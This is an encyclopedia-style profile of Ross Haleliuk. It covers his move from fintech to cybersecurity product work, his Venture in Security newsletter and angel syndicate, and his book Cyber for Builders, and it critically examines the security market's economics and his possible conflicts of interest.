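# Ross Haleliuk: cybersecurity product leader and author of Venture in Security

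## Who is Ross Haleliuk, and how did a product manager come to cybersecurity?

Ross Haleliuk is a product manager and startup founder who writes Venture in Security, a weekly newsletter on the business of cybersecurity. He also wrote *Cyber for Builders* (2023), a book on starting security companies. He grew up in Ukraine, moved to Canada at 22 and now works in San Francisco. From 2021 to 2025 he was head of product at LimaCharlie, a Californian security company. He has since co-founded a startup, which has not announced what it will sell.

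People in the industry read Haleliuk mostly to understand how its money and products move. In *A Blueprint for Building Cybersecurity Startups with Ross Haleliuk* (2024), a podcast episode from the investment firm Forgepoint Capital, he explained that when he arrived in security he found plenty of good writing on the technical side and much less on the business side. Analyst firms such as Gartner and Forrester covered the market, but mainly one product category at a time. On the front page of his newsletter, *Venture in Security*, Haleliuk reports over 22,000 subscribers and prints praise from other writers on the industry. One of them, Richard Stiennon, commends him for showing how security differs from other fields of technology. Authors pick their own endorsements, so this one is poor evidence of quality, but it fairly describes the newsletter's purpose.

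Nearly all the public information about Haleliuk's career comes from Haleliuk himself, through author biographies and podcast interviews. The hosts tend to be friendly. Lucas Nelson, who interviewed him in 2025 for Cyber Thoughts' *Ross Haleliuk*, introduced him as a friend and had invested in LimaCharlie.

### How the industry is arranged

Security vendors are companies that sell products or services for protecting computer systems. Most work on one part of the problem. Some protect laptops and servers, others filter email or control who may log in, and others sell software that collects an organisation's logs so that its staff can find attacks in them (security information and event management, or SIEM). The main buyer is the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security. The analysts and engineers who use the products every day work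 under the CISO, many of them in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks, investigates alerts and responds to them.

Haleliuk told the host of CISO Tradecraft's *How to Build a Successful Cybersecurity Startup (with Ross Haleliuk)* that CISOs often see real value in a new tool but cannot find the budget or internal support to buy it. In an interview with the podcast Resilient Cyber, he described security leaders who increasingly rely on colleagues in Slack and WhatsApp groups when they choose what to buy.

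Resellers, also known as channel partners or solution providers, sell products from many vendors, and young companies can help them reach customers. Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest Cybersecurity Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, reports the view of Cesar Enciso, who runs the reseller Evotek, that many large customers have little interest in another conversation about an established vendor, and that a new technology can help a reseller start one. A startup's first investors are individuals and small funds, who often invest before it has revenue, customers or a working product. Larger venture firms such as Forgepoint usually wait until the Series A round, when the startup has some sales.

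At a vendor, the head of product decides what the company builds next and for whom. The job involves talking to users, choosing which of their problems to solve, ranking conflicting requests, and carrying out the plan with engineers and salespeople. Haleliuk told Forgepoint Capital that he had decided some years earlier to take only jobs in product management or operations, because both mix strategy with execution and give one person enough ownership to produce results.

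### From a history degree to mortgage software

Haleliuk studied history in Kyiv, wrote a thesis on Freemasonry in Russia and wanted to go into politics. His plans changed when he emigrated. He told Forgepoint Capital that politics, law and diplomacy depend heavily on relationships, and that a network built in one country is of little use in another. In technology, as he saw it, nobody minds an accent if the work brings in revenue. He also said he dislikes zero-sum games. In Canada he took a diploma in project management and then studied technology management.

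The only source for Haleliuk's employers and dates is Stackforce's *Ross Haleliuk*, an automated copy of a career profile he wrote. Nearly every job in it starts and ends in January, which looks like a default setting, so only the years are usable. The first job listed is co-founder of the Agency for Certification and Accreditation, from 2011 to 2014. This education-technology business offered employees of public institutions and municipalities online training and certificates in subjects such as finance and public procurement. Haleliuk headed its operations, product and growth. His interviews place his move to Canada in about 2014, so he was probably living in Ukraine while he worked there.

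From 2015 to 2019 he worked in Vancouver at Moe's Home Collection, a home-furnishings company. He ran its online shopping for retail and wholesale customers, forecast demand, set the stock levels at which to reorder, and placed orders with factories abroad. By his own figures, rebuilding the company's systems for product information and prices saved about 20 hours of work a week.

Haleliuk then held two jobs in financial technology. At Mogo, a Canadian finance app with more than a million members, he led 13 engineers and testers and ran a full redesign. At Lendesk he was senior product manager for Finmo, a mortgage application product, and led the work that let brokers fetch a borrower's bank statements and tax documents in minutes. In 2020 he also started a side business selling children's books personalized with the child's name and appearance. He had a first version running in four weeks,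 but the business folded because printing on demand left too little profit.

### The offer he first refused

Haleliuk was interested in security at that point but did nothing about it until a friend asked him to join a security startup as head of product, he recalled in New North Ventures' *Navigating the Cybersecurity Landscape with Ross Haleliuk* in June 2023. He spoke to the founder, liked the vision, and went home and read about the industry for about a day. Then he messaged the friend to decline: "I cannot do this. This is insane."

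The range of cybersecurity products had put him off. A newcomer encounters many abbreviations, including MDR (managed detection and response, in which an outside team watches for attacks), XDR (extended detection and response, which combines signals from laptops, networks and cloud accounts) and SIEM. He kept finding pairs of products that overlapped only partly, so a security team would still want both. He eventually took on the challenge, but didn't tell the interviewer what had changed his mind.

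When Haleliuk told the story to Cyber Thoughts in 2025, he said he became passionate about cybersecurity and then turned his career towards it. He didn't mention the friend or the refusal. His 2023 account is closer to the event and less flattering to him, which are both reasons to prefer it.

Haleliuk joined the startup, LimaCharlie, in 2021, probably around the middle of the year. He has said that he wrote his first article on security, which led to the newsletter, after four or five months in the industry, and in April 2024 Forgepoint's host said the blog had started about two and a half years earlier. LimaCharlie had already announced a director of product the previous November, in *Welcome Amrik Randhawa* (2020).

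Haleliuk argues that a head of product need not come from security. He told New North Ventures that product management stays much the same from one industry to the next because its core is listening to customers' problems. Experts arrive with assumptions and are tempted to explain the product. Outsiders who admit what they don't know may learn faster, because they have to ask what is hard, what the team has already tried and what failed.

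He also gave reasons why outsiders may struggle in security. They bring methods from companies with millions of users, where a product manager can show two versions of a page to different groups and see within days which one works better. A security startup may have a couple of enterprise customers, and the people using the product know their field better than its maker does. He conceded that this is why security people start the vast majority of security companies. By 2025 he was noticeably less welcoming to outsiders than he had been two years earlier. He told Cyber Thoughts that the market had become so crowded that a founding team with no experience in its chosen segment would be slower than everyone else, and that founders should go with what they know. This is compatible with his earlier view, because a product manager can rely on colleagues' expertise, while a founding team needs its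 own.

Haleliuk's description of the daily work is more useful than the general argument because it follows a product from first conversation to release. To learn what customers need, a product manager must ask what a security team uses and where its defences have holes, which no sensible team tells a stranger. An incident can also wipe out a day's calls. Talking only to existing customers is easier but gives a biased picture. At the planning stage, consumer software companies bring in designers alongside engineers, whereas security companies have tended to leave designers out, assuming that technical users can read the manual. Security products also need heavier testing, because far more harm can result if the button that isolates an infected computer fails during an attack than if a food delivery app fails.

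### What LimaCharlie sells

LimaCharlie's product is the SecOps Cloud Platform, named for security operations, the work a SOC does. Security teams use it to detect threats, respond to them and automate routine steps, among other things. According to Haleliuk's Stackforce profile, customers get the security capabilities they need for as long as they need them, keep control of their data and pay only for what they use. The offer to "build what you want" makes most sense for teams with their own engineers.

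Suppose a company wants to record activity on its employees' laptops and cut an infected machine off from the network. A suite vendor would sell it a package with those two functions already connected, the vendor's own screens and settings, and quite possibly other functions the company did not ask for. With building blocks, the security team switches on the functions it wants, decides what should count as suspicious and where the records should go, and connects the response to the systems it already runs. The company pays for what it uses, and the team can drop a function it no longer needs. But the team has to do design work that a suite vendor would have done, and it needs people with the skills to do it.

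Haleliuk told CISO Tradecraft that every organisation's environment and needs are different, which makes it very hard to build a single product that fits everyone. This favours building blocks that customers can combine themselves. But in the same conversation he observed that platforms, which combine many functions buyers would otherwise get from separate tools, have been absorbing neighbouring markets. LimaCharlie falls somewhere between the two approaches. It supplies many functions and promises customers fewer vendors to deal with, but customers decide how to put the pieces together.

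The product also suits his belief that cybersecurity is about people and not tools, which he told New North Ventures underlies everything he does in the industry. He wants companies to prioritize hiring over buying tools, because a tool with no competent person behind it ends up misconfigured or sits on the network not doing what its maker intended. He may well be right, though the belief is also convenient for someone working at a company whose product is more useful to skilled users.

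The interviews show that at LimaCharlie he asked users what worked, what didn't and what was missing, and thought about how to make security products usable by people who cannot spend 50 hours learning them. His own contribution to the product is harder to establish. In his profile, he claims a rise of more than 24% in user engagement at Mogo and lists percentage savings at Moe's, but the LimaCharlie entry describes the company without mentioning any feature or result of his.

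### San Francisco and a startup in stealth

In April 2024, Haleliuk told Forgepoint Capital that he would move to San Francisco for good that June. He later wrote in *I am now based in San Francisco* that he had arrived three weeks earlier. He said he had always thought Silicon Valley and Tel Aviv were the best places in the world to build security companies, and that he was thinking of hosting a small event for local engineers and future founders.

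He left LimaCharlie within about a year of the move. He still worked there at the time of the April 2024 interview, and by the Cyber Thoughts interview in 2025 he was working on the new company. His profile lists his end date as January 2025, which may be correct, but it also gives January for almost every other date. Among later biographies, SANS's *Ross Haleliuk*, on the site of a security training organisation, calls him a startup founder and omits LimaCharlie, while SC Media's *Ross Haleliuk* describes him as co-founder and chief executive of a startup in stealth, meaning one that has not announced its product.

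The search for an idea went slowly. He told Cyber Thoughts that he and his colleagues held a long run of customer interviews. They would settle on a promising problem, ask a few friends whether they had seen anything like it, and hear that four startups were already working on it in secret. He concluded that security had no untouched problems left, only ones on which a team might have a stronger view or more experience than its rivals.

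He has not said publicly what he settled on. The profile, in a version from about April 2026, places the company "at the intersection of AI and Security" and says its backers include people from Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Sophos and Cloudflare, but gives neither the company's name nor the amount invested. All four firms sell network security, among other things, and since 2026 Haleliuk has also been community director of the Core Strength Network, a group for people who design and defend corporate networks. These connections may hint at the product or may only reflect whom he knows. The latest evidence is the 19 May issue of *Venture in Security*, which Haleliuk (2026) closed with a note that he writes the newsletter in his free time and with notices for his book, podcast and sponsorships, but none for the startup.

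## How did Venture in Security grow, and how is it tied to investing?

Haleliuk published the first Venture in Security article in February 2022. In *Announcing angel syndicate to help cybersecurity practitioners shape the future*, he wrote that the coming Thursday would be a year since that article. Venture in Security's index lists his last edit to the announcement as Tuesday, 21 February 2023, which puts the anniversary on the 23rd.

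In 2025 Haleliuk told Cyber Thoughts that he was two and a half or three years into the blog when he realized he had already written a third of a book. But the book, *Cyber for Builders*, came out in December 2023, only 22 months after February 2022, when he had earlier said the blog began. The earlier statement is better evidence because he made it while marking the blog's first anniversary. The post that seems to be the site's oldest also fits that date, since it refers to 2021 as last year. He had been in the industry for four or five months by then, so he probably joined LimaCharlie in September or October 2021, later than his other statements suggest.

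Venture in Security grew out of study notes. Haleliuk was a head of product new to security and had to learn how companies buy security products and how vendors sell them. He told Scrut that he wrote simplified notes for himself while learning. He shared one article, several people told him it was useful, and he wrote another. The only similar publication he could remember at the time was Mike Privette's Return on Security. He first published on Medium, then moved to Substack to avoid Medium's paywall.

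### Product-led growth and what followed

Haleliuk's first big subject was product-led growth, in which customers sign up for a product, try it and pay for it without first sitting through a sales demonstration. In Venture in Security's *Product-led growth in cybersecurity*, he checked 60 security products from a market map by the research firm CB Insights for four signs of this approach: public prices, access without a sales call, a permanently free version and a free trial. Nine of the 60 products showed at least three of these signs.

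He thought the reason was partly what the products are meant to do. People who install antivirus software may not feel any safer, so the vendor needs salespeople to persuade them it is worth paying for. By contrast, they can see for themselves what a password manager does. He still expected more companies to adopt the approach, because security engineers were starting to try tools at home and recommend them at work.

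Haleliuk later stopped campaigning for product-led growth. In *caveat emptor product led growth*, a Venture in Security post from about January 2024, he told long-time readers that they would probably remember him as an advocate of the approach. He had last written about it in December 2022.

By early 2023 he had also covered cyber insurance, resellers, the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester, and venture capital. *Investing in cybersecurity*, a long guide from late 2022, is typical of that period. In it, he argued that security is a hard market for part-time investors because attackers help set the pace of change, and investors have to follow what they do. He also believed that security startups go out of business less often than others because larger companies buy them for their technology or staff, though he admitted that his evidence was anecdotal.

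The newsletter now comes out on Tuesdays, and its index listed more than 200 posts by June 2026. Recent issues often develop a single idea. In January 2026, Haleliuk looked at how ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, planned to compete with the largest security vendors. That May, Haleliuk compared security to weight training, where most results come from repeating a few dull exercises for years. The equivalents in security include installing software updates and removing access employees no longer need.

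### How many people read it

The most detailed audience figures are on Venture in Security's *Sponsor* page, where Haleliuk sells advertising. For January 2026, he reports more than 20,000 active subscribers, an open rate of about 30–40%, and roughly 8,000 to 32,000 reads per article. On the home page, he gives an undated count of over 22,000 subscribers. Because that count has no date and both counts are rounded, the gap between them is a poor measure of growth.

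Speaker biographies give much larger numbers. His biography on the SANS website lists more than 500,000 annual readers for the newsletter, and a later biography lists 750,000. A subscriber count includes each address on the mailing list once, while an annual readership total can count the same person again for every article and include people who follow a link from LinkedIn but never subscribe.

The two sets of figures are compatible if "readers" means reads, so that someone who opened every issue could count as 50 annual readers. Fifty issues a year would total 400,000 reads at 8,000 per issue, or 1.6 million at 32,000. If the biographies mean 500,000 different people, the figures on the sponsor page don't support that.

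These numbers probably all come from Haleliuk, who has a reason to make them look good. But he also tells potential sponsors that the link in an emailed advert gets only about 20 to 100 clicks, or somewhat more.

### The angel syndicate

In February 2023 he announced the Venture in Security Angel Syndicate, a group whose members pool small sums to invest in security startups, deal by deal. He argued that engineers and analysts increasingly choose the tools their companies use, while a small number of venture firms and security executives decide which startups get funded. He thought traditional investors struggled to judge technical products and often backed ones that promised a lot but solved no real problem.

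Members have to be accredited investors, which means meeting a financial threshold that varies by country. People below the threshold can still help by finding startups or making introductions. Most members work hands-on in security, which set the group apart from Silicon Valley CISO Investments, an older syndicate that admitted only CISOs. According to the group's page on Venture in Security, it backs US-based companies, mainly at the seed stage, when they may have little or no revenue.

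Haleliuk explained how syndicates work in Venture in Security's *Fundamentals of angel investing via syndicates for cybersecurity founders and security professionals*. The lead finds a startup and agrees with its founders how much the group may invest, typically $50,000 to $300,000. The lead then checks the business and sends members a memo on the case for investing and the risks. Each member is free to join or decline any deal. The syndicate's minimum investment was $2,000 to $2,500. Once the group reaches its limit, late money goes back to the members who sent it. The startup's ownership records show one investor instead of dozens, which makes it easier for the startup to raise money later.

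A lead receives no salary but typically takes 20% of any profit the members make, a share called carried interest. Venture firms usually take a similar share, but they also charge their investors around 2% of the fund each year to cover salaries and other costs.

In an example with invented numbers, a lead puts in $10,000 and 30 members put in $3,000 each, for a total of $100,000. Legal costs take $5,000, so the startup receives $95,000, including $2,850 from each member. Some years later, a larger company buys the startup, and the group's stake sells for $380,000, four times what the startup received. Each member's share is $11,400, a profit of $8,400 on the original $3,000. The lead takes 20% of that profit, or $1,680, and the member keeps $9,720. The lead collects $50,400 from the 30 members, plus $38,000 from the lead's own stake. If the startup fails instead, everyone loses their whole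 investment and the lead earns nothing for the work.

Haleliuk's own examples follow the same method, but one miscalculates a tenfold return. It shows a member turning $10,000 into $92,000, when the correct figure after the lead's share is $82,000. He also warned that failure is the most likely outcome, and that angels often sell their stakes to later investors at a discount instead of waiting for the company to be sold or go public.

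He wrote that angels' incentives align perfectly with the founder's because angels invest their own money. This is truer of members than of a lead. In the example above, the lead earns more from the members' profits than from the lead's own stake, so the lead benefits from persuading more people to join a deal.

The syndicate's page names no company it has invested in. Its size, results and number of completed deals are therefore undocumented, and outsiders cannot tell whether practitioners have picked better startups than venture firms. The Cybersecurity Defenders Podcast introduced Haleliuk as the syndicate's co-lead.

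### Scouting, advising and a podcast

Haleliuk's interest in investing is about as old as the newsletter. In *The future will be people-focused and product-led*, which the index lists before a May 2022 post, he said he had spent six months learning about venture capital through books, courses and fellowships. He had also begun working as a scout for several venture firms. Scouts look for promising startups and introduce them to a fund. That July, Haleliuk (2022) picked five security companies for a fantasy fund in *My imaginary VC investment portfolio*.

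Haleliuk was already preparing to invest when Venture in Security was only a few months old. He told Cyber Thoughts that venture capital came into his writing gradually, after product, sales and marketing, which may be a fair description of the newsletter's subjects.

By February 2023, Haleliuk was also helping investors understand the industry, advising startups on how to reach customers, and making his first angel investments. By the end of 2022, more than 200 founders, advisers and investors had joined Building Cyber Collective, a community he founded, according to ITSPmagazine's *A Conversation With Ross Haleliuk, Angel Syndicate Lead at Venture in Security*.

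In May 2024 he launched the podcast Inside the Network with Sid Trivedi and Mahendra Ramsinghani. He wrote in Venture in Security's *Announcing Inside the Network Podcast* that they planned to interview the most influential founders, executives and investors in security about how they built their companies. The first guest was Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike. Podnews' *Podcasts with Sid Trivedi* lists more recent guests, including Kyle Hanslovan of Huntress and Rob Lee of Dragos. The episode titles promote the value of the guests' companies, which suggests that the interviews offer founders' own accounts more than hard questioning.

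### Writing about a market he works in

These activities help explain why Haleliuk knows so much about the industry. They also mean he has had a financial interest in parts of it for as long as he has written about it.

Haleliuk was open about his employer when he wrote about it directly. In his early post on product-led growth, he listed LimaCharlie as a promising company and added that he led product there. In Venture in Security's *LimaCharlie Secures 5.45 Million in Seed Funding*, he introduced the May 2022 funding round as personal news, quoted the company's press release and gave five reasons he was excited. He left out the company's valuation, which an outside reporter would probably have wanted. Lamothe-Brassard (2022) put it at $24 million in *LimaCharlie Secures 5.45 Million in Seed Funding Led by Susa Ventures*.

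The influence of a job is harder to see in posts on general subjects. In his investment thesis on business software as a whole, Haleliuk praised products that give people "the capabilities they need, for however long they need them". His employer, LimaCharlie, used almost the same words in its press release. He did not mention the company in the thesis, so someone who read only the thesis would not have known how closely it matched LimaCharlie's sales pitch. He may have held the view before he took the job, or brought it to the company himself.

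The late-2022 guide to investing contains a smaller example. Haleliuk named Sands Capital as a firm with a strong security practice and quoted Mark McGovern, who worked there, on how hard it is for buyers to know whether a security product will work. Sands had invested in LimaCharlie that May. Haleliuk had listed it among the investors in his funding post, but he did not repeat the connection where he praised the firm and quoted McGovern. McGovern's point is reasonable regardless of who funds LimaCharlie, so the omission probably did readers little harm.

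Vendors also pay to appear in the newsletter. Each issue has room for one sponsor, whose text appears near the top under a notice that the sponsor brought readers the issue. Haleliuk's published rules bar sponsors from influencing the article, and he reserves the right to turn companies away. Two issues from May 2026 offer some evidence that sponsors don't influence the articles. In one, Varonis advertised that it could find every AI system a company uses, while the article criticized vendors that overpromise and argued that companies do not need 200 disconnected tools. In the other, Island advertised better control over AI tools above an article arguing that old, basic precautions still work against attackers who use AI.

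He has been less strict about another of his rules, that sponsors should spell out every abbreviation and substantiate every claim. Island's advert used SASE and MCP without explaining either, and Varonis gave percentages for companies' use of AI without naming a source. Two issues are not enough to tell whether the prospect of sponsorship affects which companies he criticizes over several years.

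His investments raise a similar difficulty. In his guide to syndicates, he called himself "inherently biased" as the leader of one, but neither the sponsor page nor the syndicate's page lists the companies he holds shares in or advises. In Venture in Security's *Angel investors are arguably the most critical part*, he wrote that he likes to ask himself whether he can help a company reach its next stage. With 20,000 subscribers, he can help a startup just by mentioning it, so a list of his holdings would be useful to readers.

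The syndicate created a conflict of interest for its members as well. On its page, it told founders that members could recommend a startup's product at work and get their employers to adopt it. A member who does this may sincerely think the product is the best available, but also stands to profit if the startup grows. The page included no request that members tell their employers about the investment.

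Since becoming a founder, Haleliuk has also been writing about possible competitors. His startup's backers include people from Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, and both companies were among the rivals in his January 2026 article on ServiceNow. Until he announces what the startup sells, readers cannot tell which of the companies he covers compete with it.

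## What does Cyber for Builders say about the security market?

Haleliuk started turning the newsletter into a book in August or September 2023, and it was on sale by mid-December. In April 2024 he told Forgepoint Capital that old posts had given him about a quarter of the work, and he gave CISO Tradecraft the same figure, though he later remembered it as a third. He shortened the posts, tied them together and added contributions from more than 50 founders, investors and other people in the industry.

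Haleliuk self-published *Cyber for Builders* (2023), a 236-page paperback, under the name Venture in Security Press. Experienced security entrepreneurs Caleb Sima and Jeremiah Grossman wrote forewords. On the book's web page, Haleliuk notes that most security books address hackers, security staff or the general public. He wrote his for "builders", meaning mainly founders, but also engineers, product managers, salespeople and investors.

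Part one of the book covers the foundations of the industry, and part two introduces the investors, resellers, analysts, insurers, regulators and acquirers around it. Part three covers trends that, according to Venture in Security Press' *Announcing the Release of Cyber for Builders, a Guidebook for Cybersecurity Entrepreneurs* (2024), include a move from "promise-based" to "evidence-based" security and the rise of "data gravity", the tendency of a large store of data to attract the tools that use it. Part four gives advice on finding a problem, hiring, building products and raising money. Part five explains why security startups fail, and in part six Haleliuk urges founders to stop following other companies' playbooks.

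### A market without a typical buyer

On the first page, Haleliuk calls security a horizontal market, one that cuts across every industry and technology. He contrasted it with financial technology on CISO Tradecraft, saying that a company can ignore payment processing if it doesn't charge anyone, but has to secure whatever it builds. In 2025 he told Cyber Thoughts that he thinks of security as a property of software, much like speed or freedom from bugs.

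The customers are just as varied. In Haleliuk's example, Uber and a school district in Kentucky may have the same problem, but the district cannot hire the same engineers and will probably need a different product.

In this argument, Haleliuk explains who needs security better than who pays for it. Companies still budget for familiar categories such as laptop protection, email security and identity, so a founder usually has to sell into one of them. Haleliuk himself says the core categories have barely changed in a decade or two.

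The alternative is to create a category, which the book treats as a disadvantage because the first company has to educate the market. Customers have no budget for the product and may doubt that the problem exists. Haleliuk told CISO Tradecraft that buyers rarely pay attention until four or five companies, perhaps ten, are working on the same thing.

Buyers in an established category have budgets, but competitors already sell them products that are good enough. Marketers will try almost any tool that might bring more people to the company's website, because their employers judge them by that traffic. Security teams have much less to gain from a new tool if their current one satisfies the auditors and causes little trouble. Haleliuk pointed to email security, where Proofpoint and Mimecast still dominate after more than a decade of challenges from startups.

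In the book, he also claimed that no security company had a double-digit share of the market. He later qualified this in the CISO Tradecraft interview, saying that several platform companies would reach double digits if one added up everything they sold, but he gave no figures.

### Who else decides what sells

$9 of every $10 spent on security goes through resellers, according to a figure Forgepoint's host quoted from the book. But resellers have little reason to promote a startup, because they already know how to sell established products and earn larger commissions on expensive ones. Haleliuk advises founders to sell directly at first, then approach resellers with proof that customers are buying.

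Analysts, insurers and regulators influence sales without handling the product. Haleliuk discussed them further in *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons*, a June 2024 post written with Mayank Dhiman, then head of security engineering at the software company Notion. The two argued that analyst firms collect information from vendors and customers and sell recommendations to both, but that their charts don't show which product is more likely to stop a breach. Insurers see what goes wrong at many companies but, according to the post, lack the expertise to interpret it and have no incentive to publish it. Some compliance standards require training against password phishing even at companies whose login systems already resist it.

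When Forgepoint's host asked how security companies fail, Haleliuk put founders falling in love with a solution first. He also described engineers who see the same problem at Google and then at Dropbox, and assume every company has it when perhaps only the most advanced 1% or 2% do. Early sales can hide this mistake because a hundred or two hundred security teams may be sophisticated enough to want the product. The startup signs up famous customers and expands before discovering that few others need it.

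Haleliuk is equally wary of founders who spend a year building a product in private and then hire someone to sell it. He wants founders to make the first sales themselves so they learn what customers will pay for.

### Lemons and silver bullets

The June 2024 post also contains Haleliuk's fullest explanation of why security buyers behave as they do. He and Dhiman argued that security is a market for silver bullets, in which neither the buyer nor the seller can tell beforehand whether a product will work. The post came out six months after the book, but the book may already have included a shorter version of the argument. In 2025 the host of Cyber Thoughts praised a "nice section" on the idea, apparently referring to the book.

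The idea comes from Ian Grigg, a financial cryptographer, whom the post credits throughout. Grigg was using the phrase on his blog, Financial Cryptography (2006), two years before he wrote the essay that Haleliuk and Dhiman discuss. He was disagreeing with the security researcher Ross Anderson, who had compared security to a market for lemons, as Bruce Schneier also did in 2007. People in the field had already read the essay when Haleliuk found it. Geer (2018) connected it with a "maddening proliferation of vendors", noting that venture firms had funded 279 new ones in 2016.

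"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows its faults, while the buyer has to guess. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, so owners of good ones are reluctant to sell. Guarantees and inspections can help because the seller has information about the car to reveal.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, placed this market in a table with three others. The examples here come mostly from Haleliuk and Dhiman:

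| | Buyer has enough information | Buyer lacks information |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has enough information | Efficient goods (a new laptop) | Lemons (a used car) |
| Seller lacks information | Limes (travel insurance, where travellers know their own plans) | Silver bullets (security) |

Grigg argued that security belongs in the last box because of the attacker. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but staging a break-in shows little about how the alarm will perform against a real burglar who is looking for its gaps. Software has the same problem. The industry has developed shared tests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but Haleliuk and Dhiman pointed out that vendors can tune their products to a published test without improving protection.

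That example weakens their case a little. A vendor that has tuned its product to a test knows better than its customers how little the score means. It also knows about its own unfixed bugs and some of its customers' breaches. Security therefore looks like a market for lemons with respect to past performance and a market for silver bullets with respect to the next new attack. Grigg acknowledged that he knew of no research testing either theory and was relying on anecdotes.

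### Choosing between two products

Grigg gave a simple formula for what a security product is worth. If an attack would cost *C* and has probability *p*, the expected loss is *C* × *p*. A product that cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s* saves:

*C* × *p* × (*S* + *s* − *S* × *s*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a CISO expects a 5% chance each year of a breach costing $20 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. The company protects its laptops with an established vendor's product, which supposedly halves the chance of a breach. A startup sells a product at the same price and claims it cuts the chance by 60%. Neither product reduces the cost of a breach that does happen, so *S* is zero. If both claims are right, the established product reduces the expected loss by $500,000 a year and the startup's by $600,000.

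A CISO can try two security products on a few machines, count how many old attacks each one catches and see whether it slows the laptops down. Haleliuk told Cyber Thoughts that such trials mainly measure how much work a product will create for the security team. Even after a buyer compared five products this way, neither the buyer nor the vendors would know which one would catch a new kind of attack.

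Suppose that replacing the software, retraining the analysts and reconnecting other systems would cost $300,000. Even if the startup's claim were true, the company would need three years to recover that money. If the new product turned out to be no better than the old one, the company would never get it back.

A CISO may also have to defend the choice of product after a breach. One who bought the market leader can say that most other companies made the same choice, while one who bought from a startup will have to explain why. Grigg argued that buyers worry more about bad publicity and blame than about the direct cost of a breach. CISOs might therefore keep the established product even if they think the startup's is better.

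Because buyers cannot judge the product, they look at who is selling it. Haleliuk and Dhiman's list of signals includes well-known investors, famous customers, founders who served in the Israeli military or a US intelligence agency, and recommendations from peers. They suspect that even the size of a vendor's conference booth matters. Grigg took the idea of signals from the economist Michael Spence, who studied how employers use degrees to choose staff. In his model, a degree is informative to an employer only if less productive people find it harder to get. A large booth fails this test because any vendor with enough investor money can rent one.

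Reputation then reinforces itself. Grigg imagined three companies that each use a different security product. If one suffers a breach, the others can blame it for lacking the products they use, so the safest course is for all three to buy the same set. That set becomes "best practice", and dropping any part of it is risky, even a part that does little good. Haleliuk and Dhiman gave the example of requiring employees to change their passwords every 90 days, a rule many companies keep despite evidence that it may do more harm than good. They also wrote that buyers in 2024 needed an extra reason not to choose CrowdStrike for laptops or Wiz for the cloud.

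Haleliuk gave Cyber Thoughts a more extreme example of how hard it is to leave a vendor. He said a security leader who has spent $15 million getting a product to work may hate it, but would be fired for asking the finance chief to replace it. This conflates the money already spent with the cost of switching. The $15 million is gone whether or not the company switches, so it isn't a reason to keep the product, but the cost of installing a replacement is. His prediction may still be right, because few executives want to admit that they wasted $15 million.

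In the same interview, he said that security buyers switch products in large numbers only when there is a major change in the technology they use or a new kind of attack that their existing tools cannot stop. A slightly better product, with or without AI, was not enough. Okta, which manages employees' logins, started in 2009 and struggled until Microsoft began pushing customers towards its own cloud software around 2014. CrowdStrike benefited when attackers got past older antivirus products, which looked for known malicious files.

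Haleliuk and Dhiman proposed several remedies, including independent testing, more openness between security teams and easier product trials. Easier trials would help less than the two men hoped if, as Haleliuk later said, trials mostly measure the work involved. Their better suggestion was to build systems that resist whole classes of attack. For example, memory protections in modern operating systems have made it much harder to exploit buffer overflows, in which a program writes data beyond the space set aside for it. Engineers can examine and test such protections without guessing which attacker will come next.

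### Awards, sales and reviews

Haleliuk's SANS biography says *Cyber for Builders* won the organisation's "Book of the Year" award. SANS Institute lists it as the 2024 Committee winner in the category for books and articles. The Community award went to *Stronger Together* by David Meece and Emily Zakkak. A panel of SANS experts picks the Committee winner and an open vote decides the Community award, according to SANS Institute's *The Story Behind the SANS Difference Makers Awards*.

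In *Support my work*, Haleliuk asked his readers to vote when the book was one of five finalists for this award. There were two winners, which "Book of the Year" does not make clear. Experts chose his book and the other won the vote, so his appeal to readers does not explain the prize.

Haleliuk also said in that appeal that the book was an "instant bestseller on Amazon", but he gave no date, category or sales rank. Amazon ranks books within many narrow categories, and a new book can lead one of them with modest sales. In June 2024 he reported sales of just over 2,260 copies, and by the time of the appeal the total was nearly 3,500. That is a good result for a self-published book aimed at people starting security companies, but far below what a bestseller usually sells.

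The praise on the book's web page consists of endorsements, mostly from founders and investors. One is from Sima, who wrote a foreword. The press release quoted two of these endorsements as examples of "stellar reviews".

*Cyber for Builders* averages about 4.3 out of 5 across 46 Goodreads ratings, below the 4.9 that Haleliuk reported from around 80 Amazon reviews. One reader found the book comprehensive and well written but "completely devoid of examples / case studies", and therefore hard to remember. Another, Chris Magic, wanted evidence for some of its claims about businesses. Dhruv Ahuja was more positive and thought founders outside security could learn from it too.

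Magic's criticism also applies to some of the interviews. Haleliuk told CISO Tradecraft that building in private for a year and then hiring a salesperson had never worked in human history, but gave no examples. He used an example well on Cyber Thoughts, where he said that Zscaler's founder put $50 million of his own money into the company, which let it survive until large numbers of customers moved to the cloud. He argued that a startup relying on venture capital would have run out of money before then.

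He also said in that interview that he no longer agrees with parts of the book and will eventually have to rewrite them. He did not say which parts.

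## What has the newsletter said about AI since 2023?

Since 2023, Haleliuk has argued in Venture in Security that AI will change the work of attackers and security teams faster than it changes how companies buy security. His first posts about AI covered startups that protect AI systems. By 2026, he was mostly asking which established security products AI would make unnecessary.

### Mapping the companies that secure AI

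Haleliuk published his first map of startups that secure AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A VentureBeat article that apparently accompanied the map argued that people were discussing how AI would help attackers and defenders but paying too little attention to protecting the AI itself. He updated the map that July in Venture in Security's *Securing AI* (2023). He left out tools for compliance, governance and privacy, as well as ordinary security products that use AI.

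He placed each company by how much money it had raised and how many LinkedIn followers it had. Outsiders could see both numbers, and he wanted to keep his own bias out. He conceded that neither was a true sign of business success, but thought both correlated with progress in the market.

Funding and follower counts are better measures of attention than of customer adoption. CalypsoAI had just raised $23 million, which moved it along the funding axis whether or not it had gained a customer. News of a funding round can also attract followers, so the two axes may partly measure the same thing.

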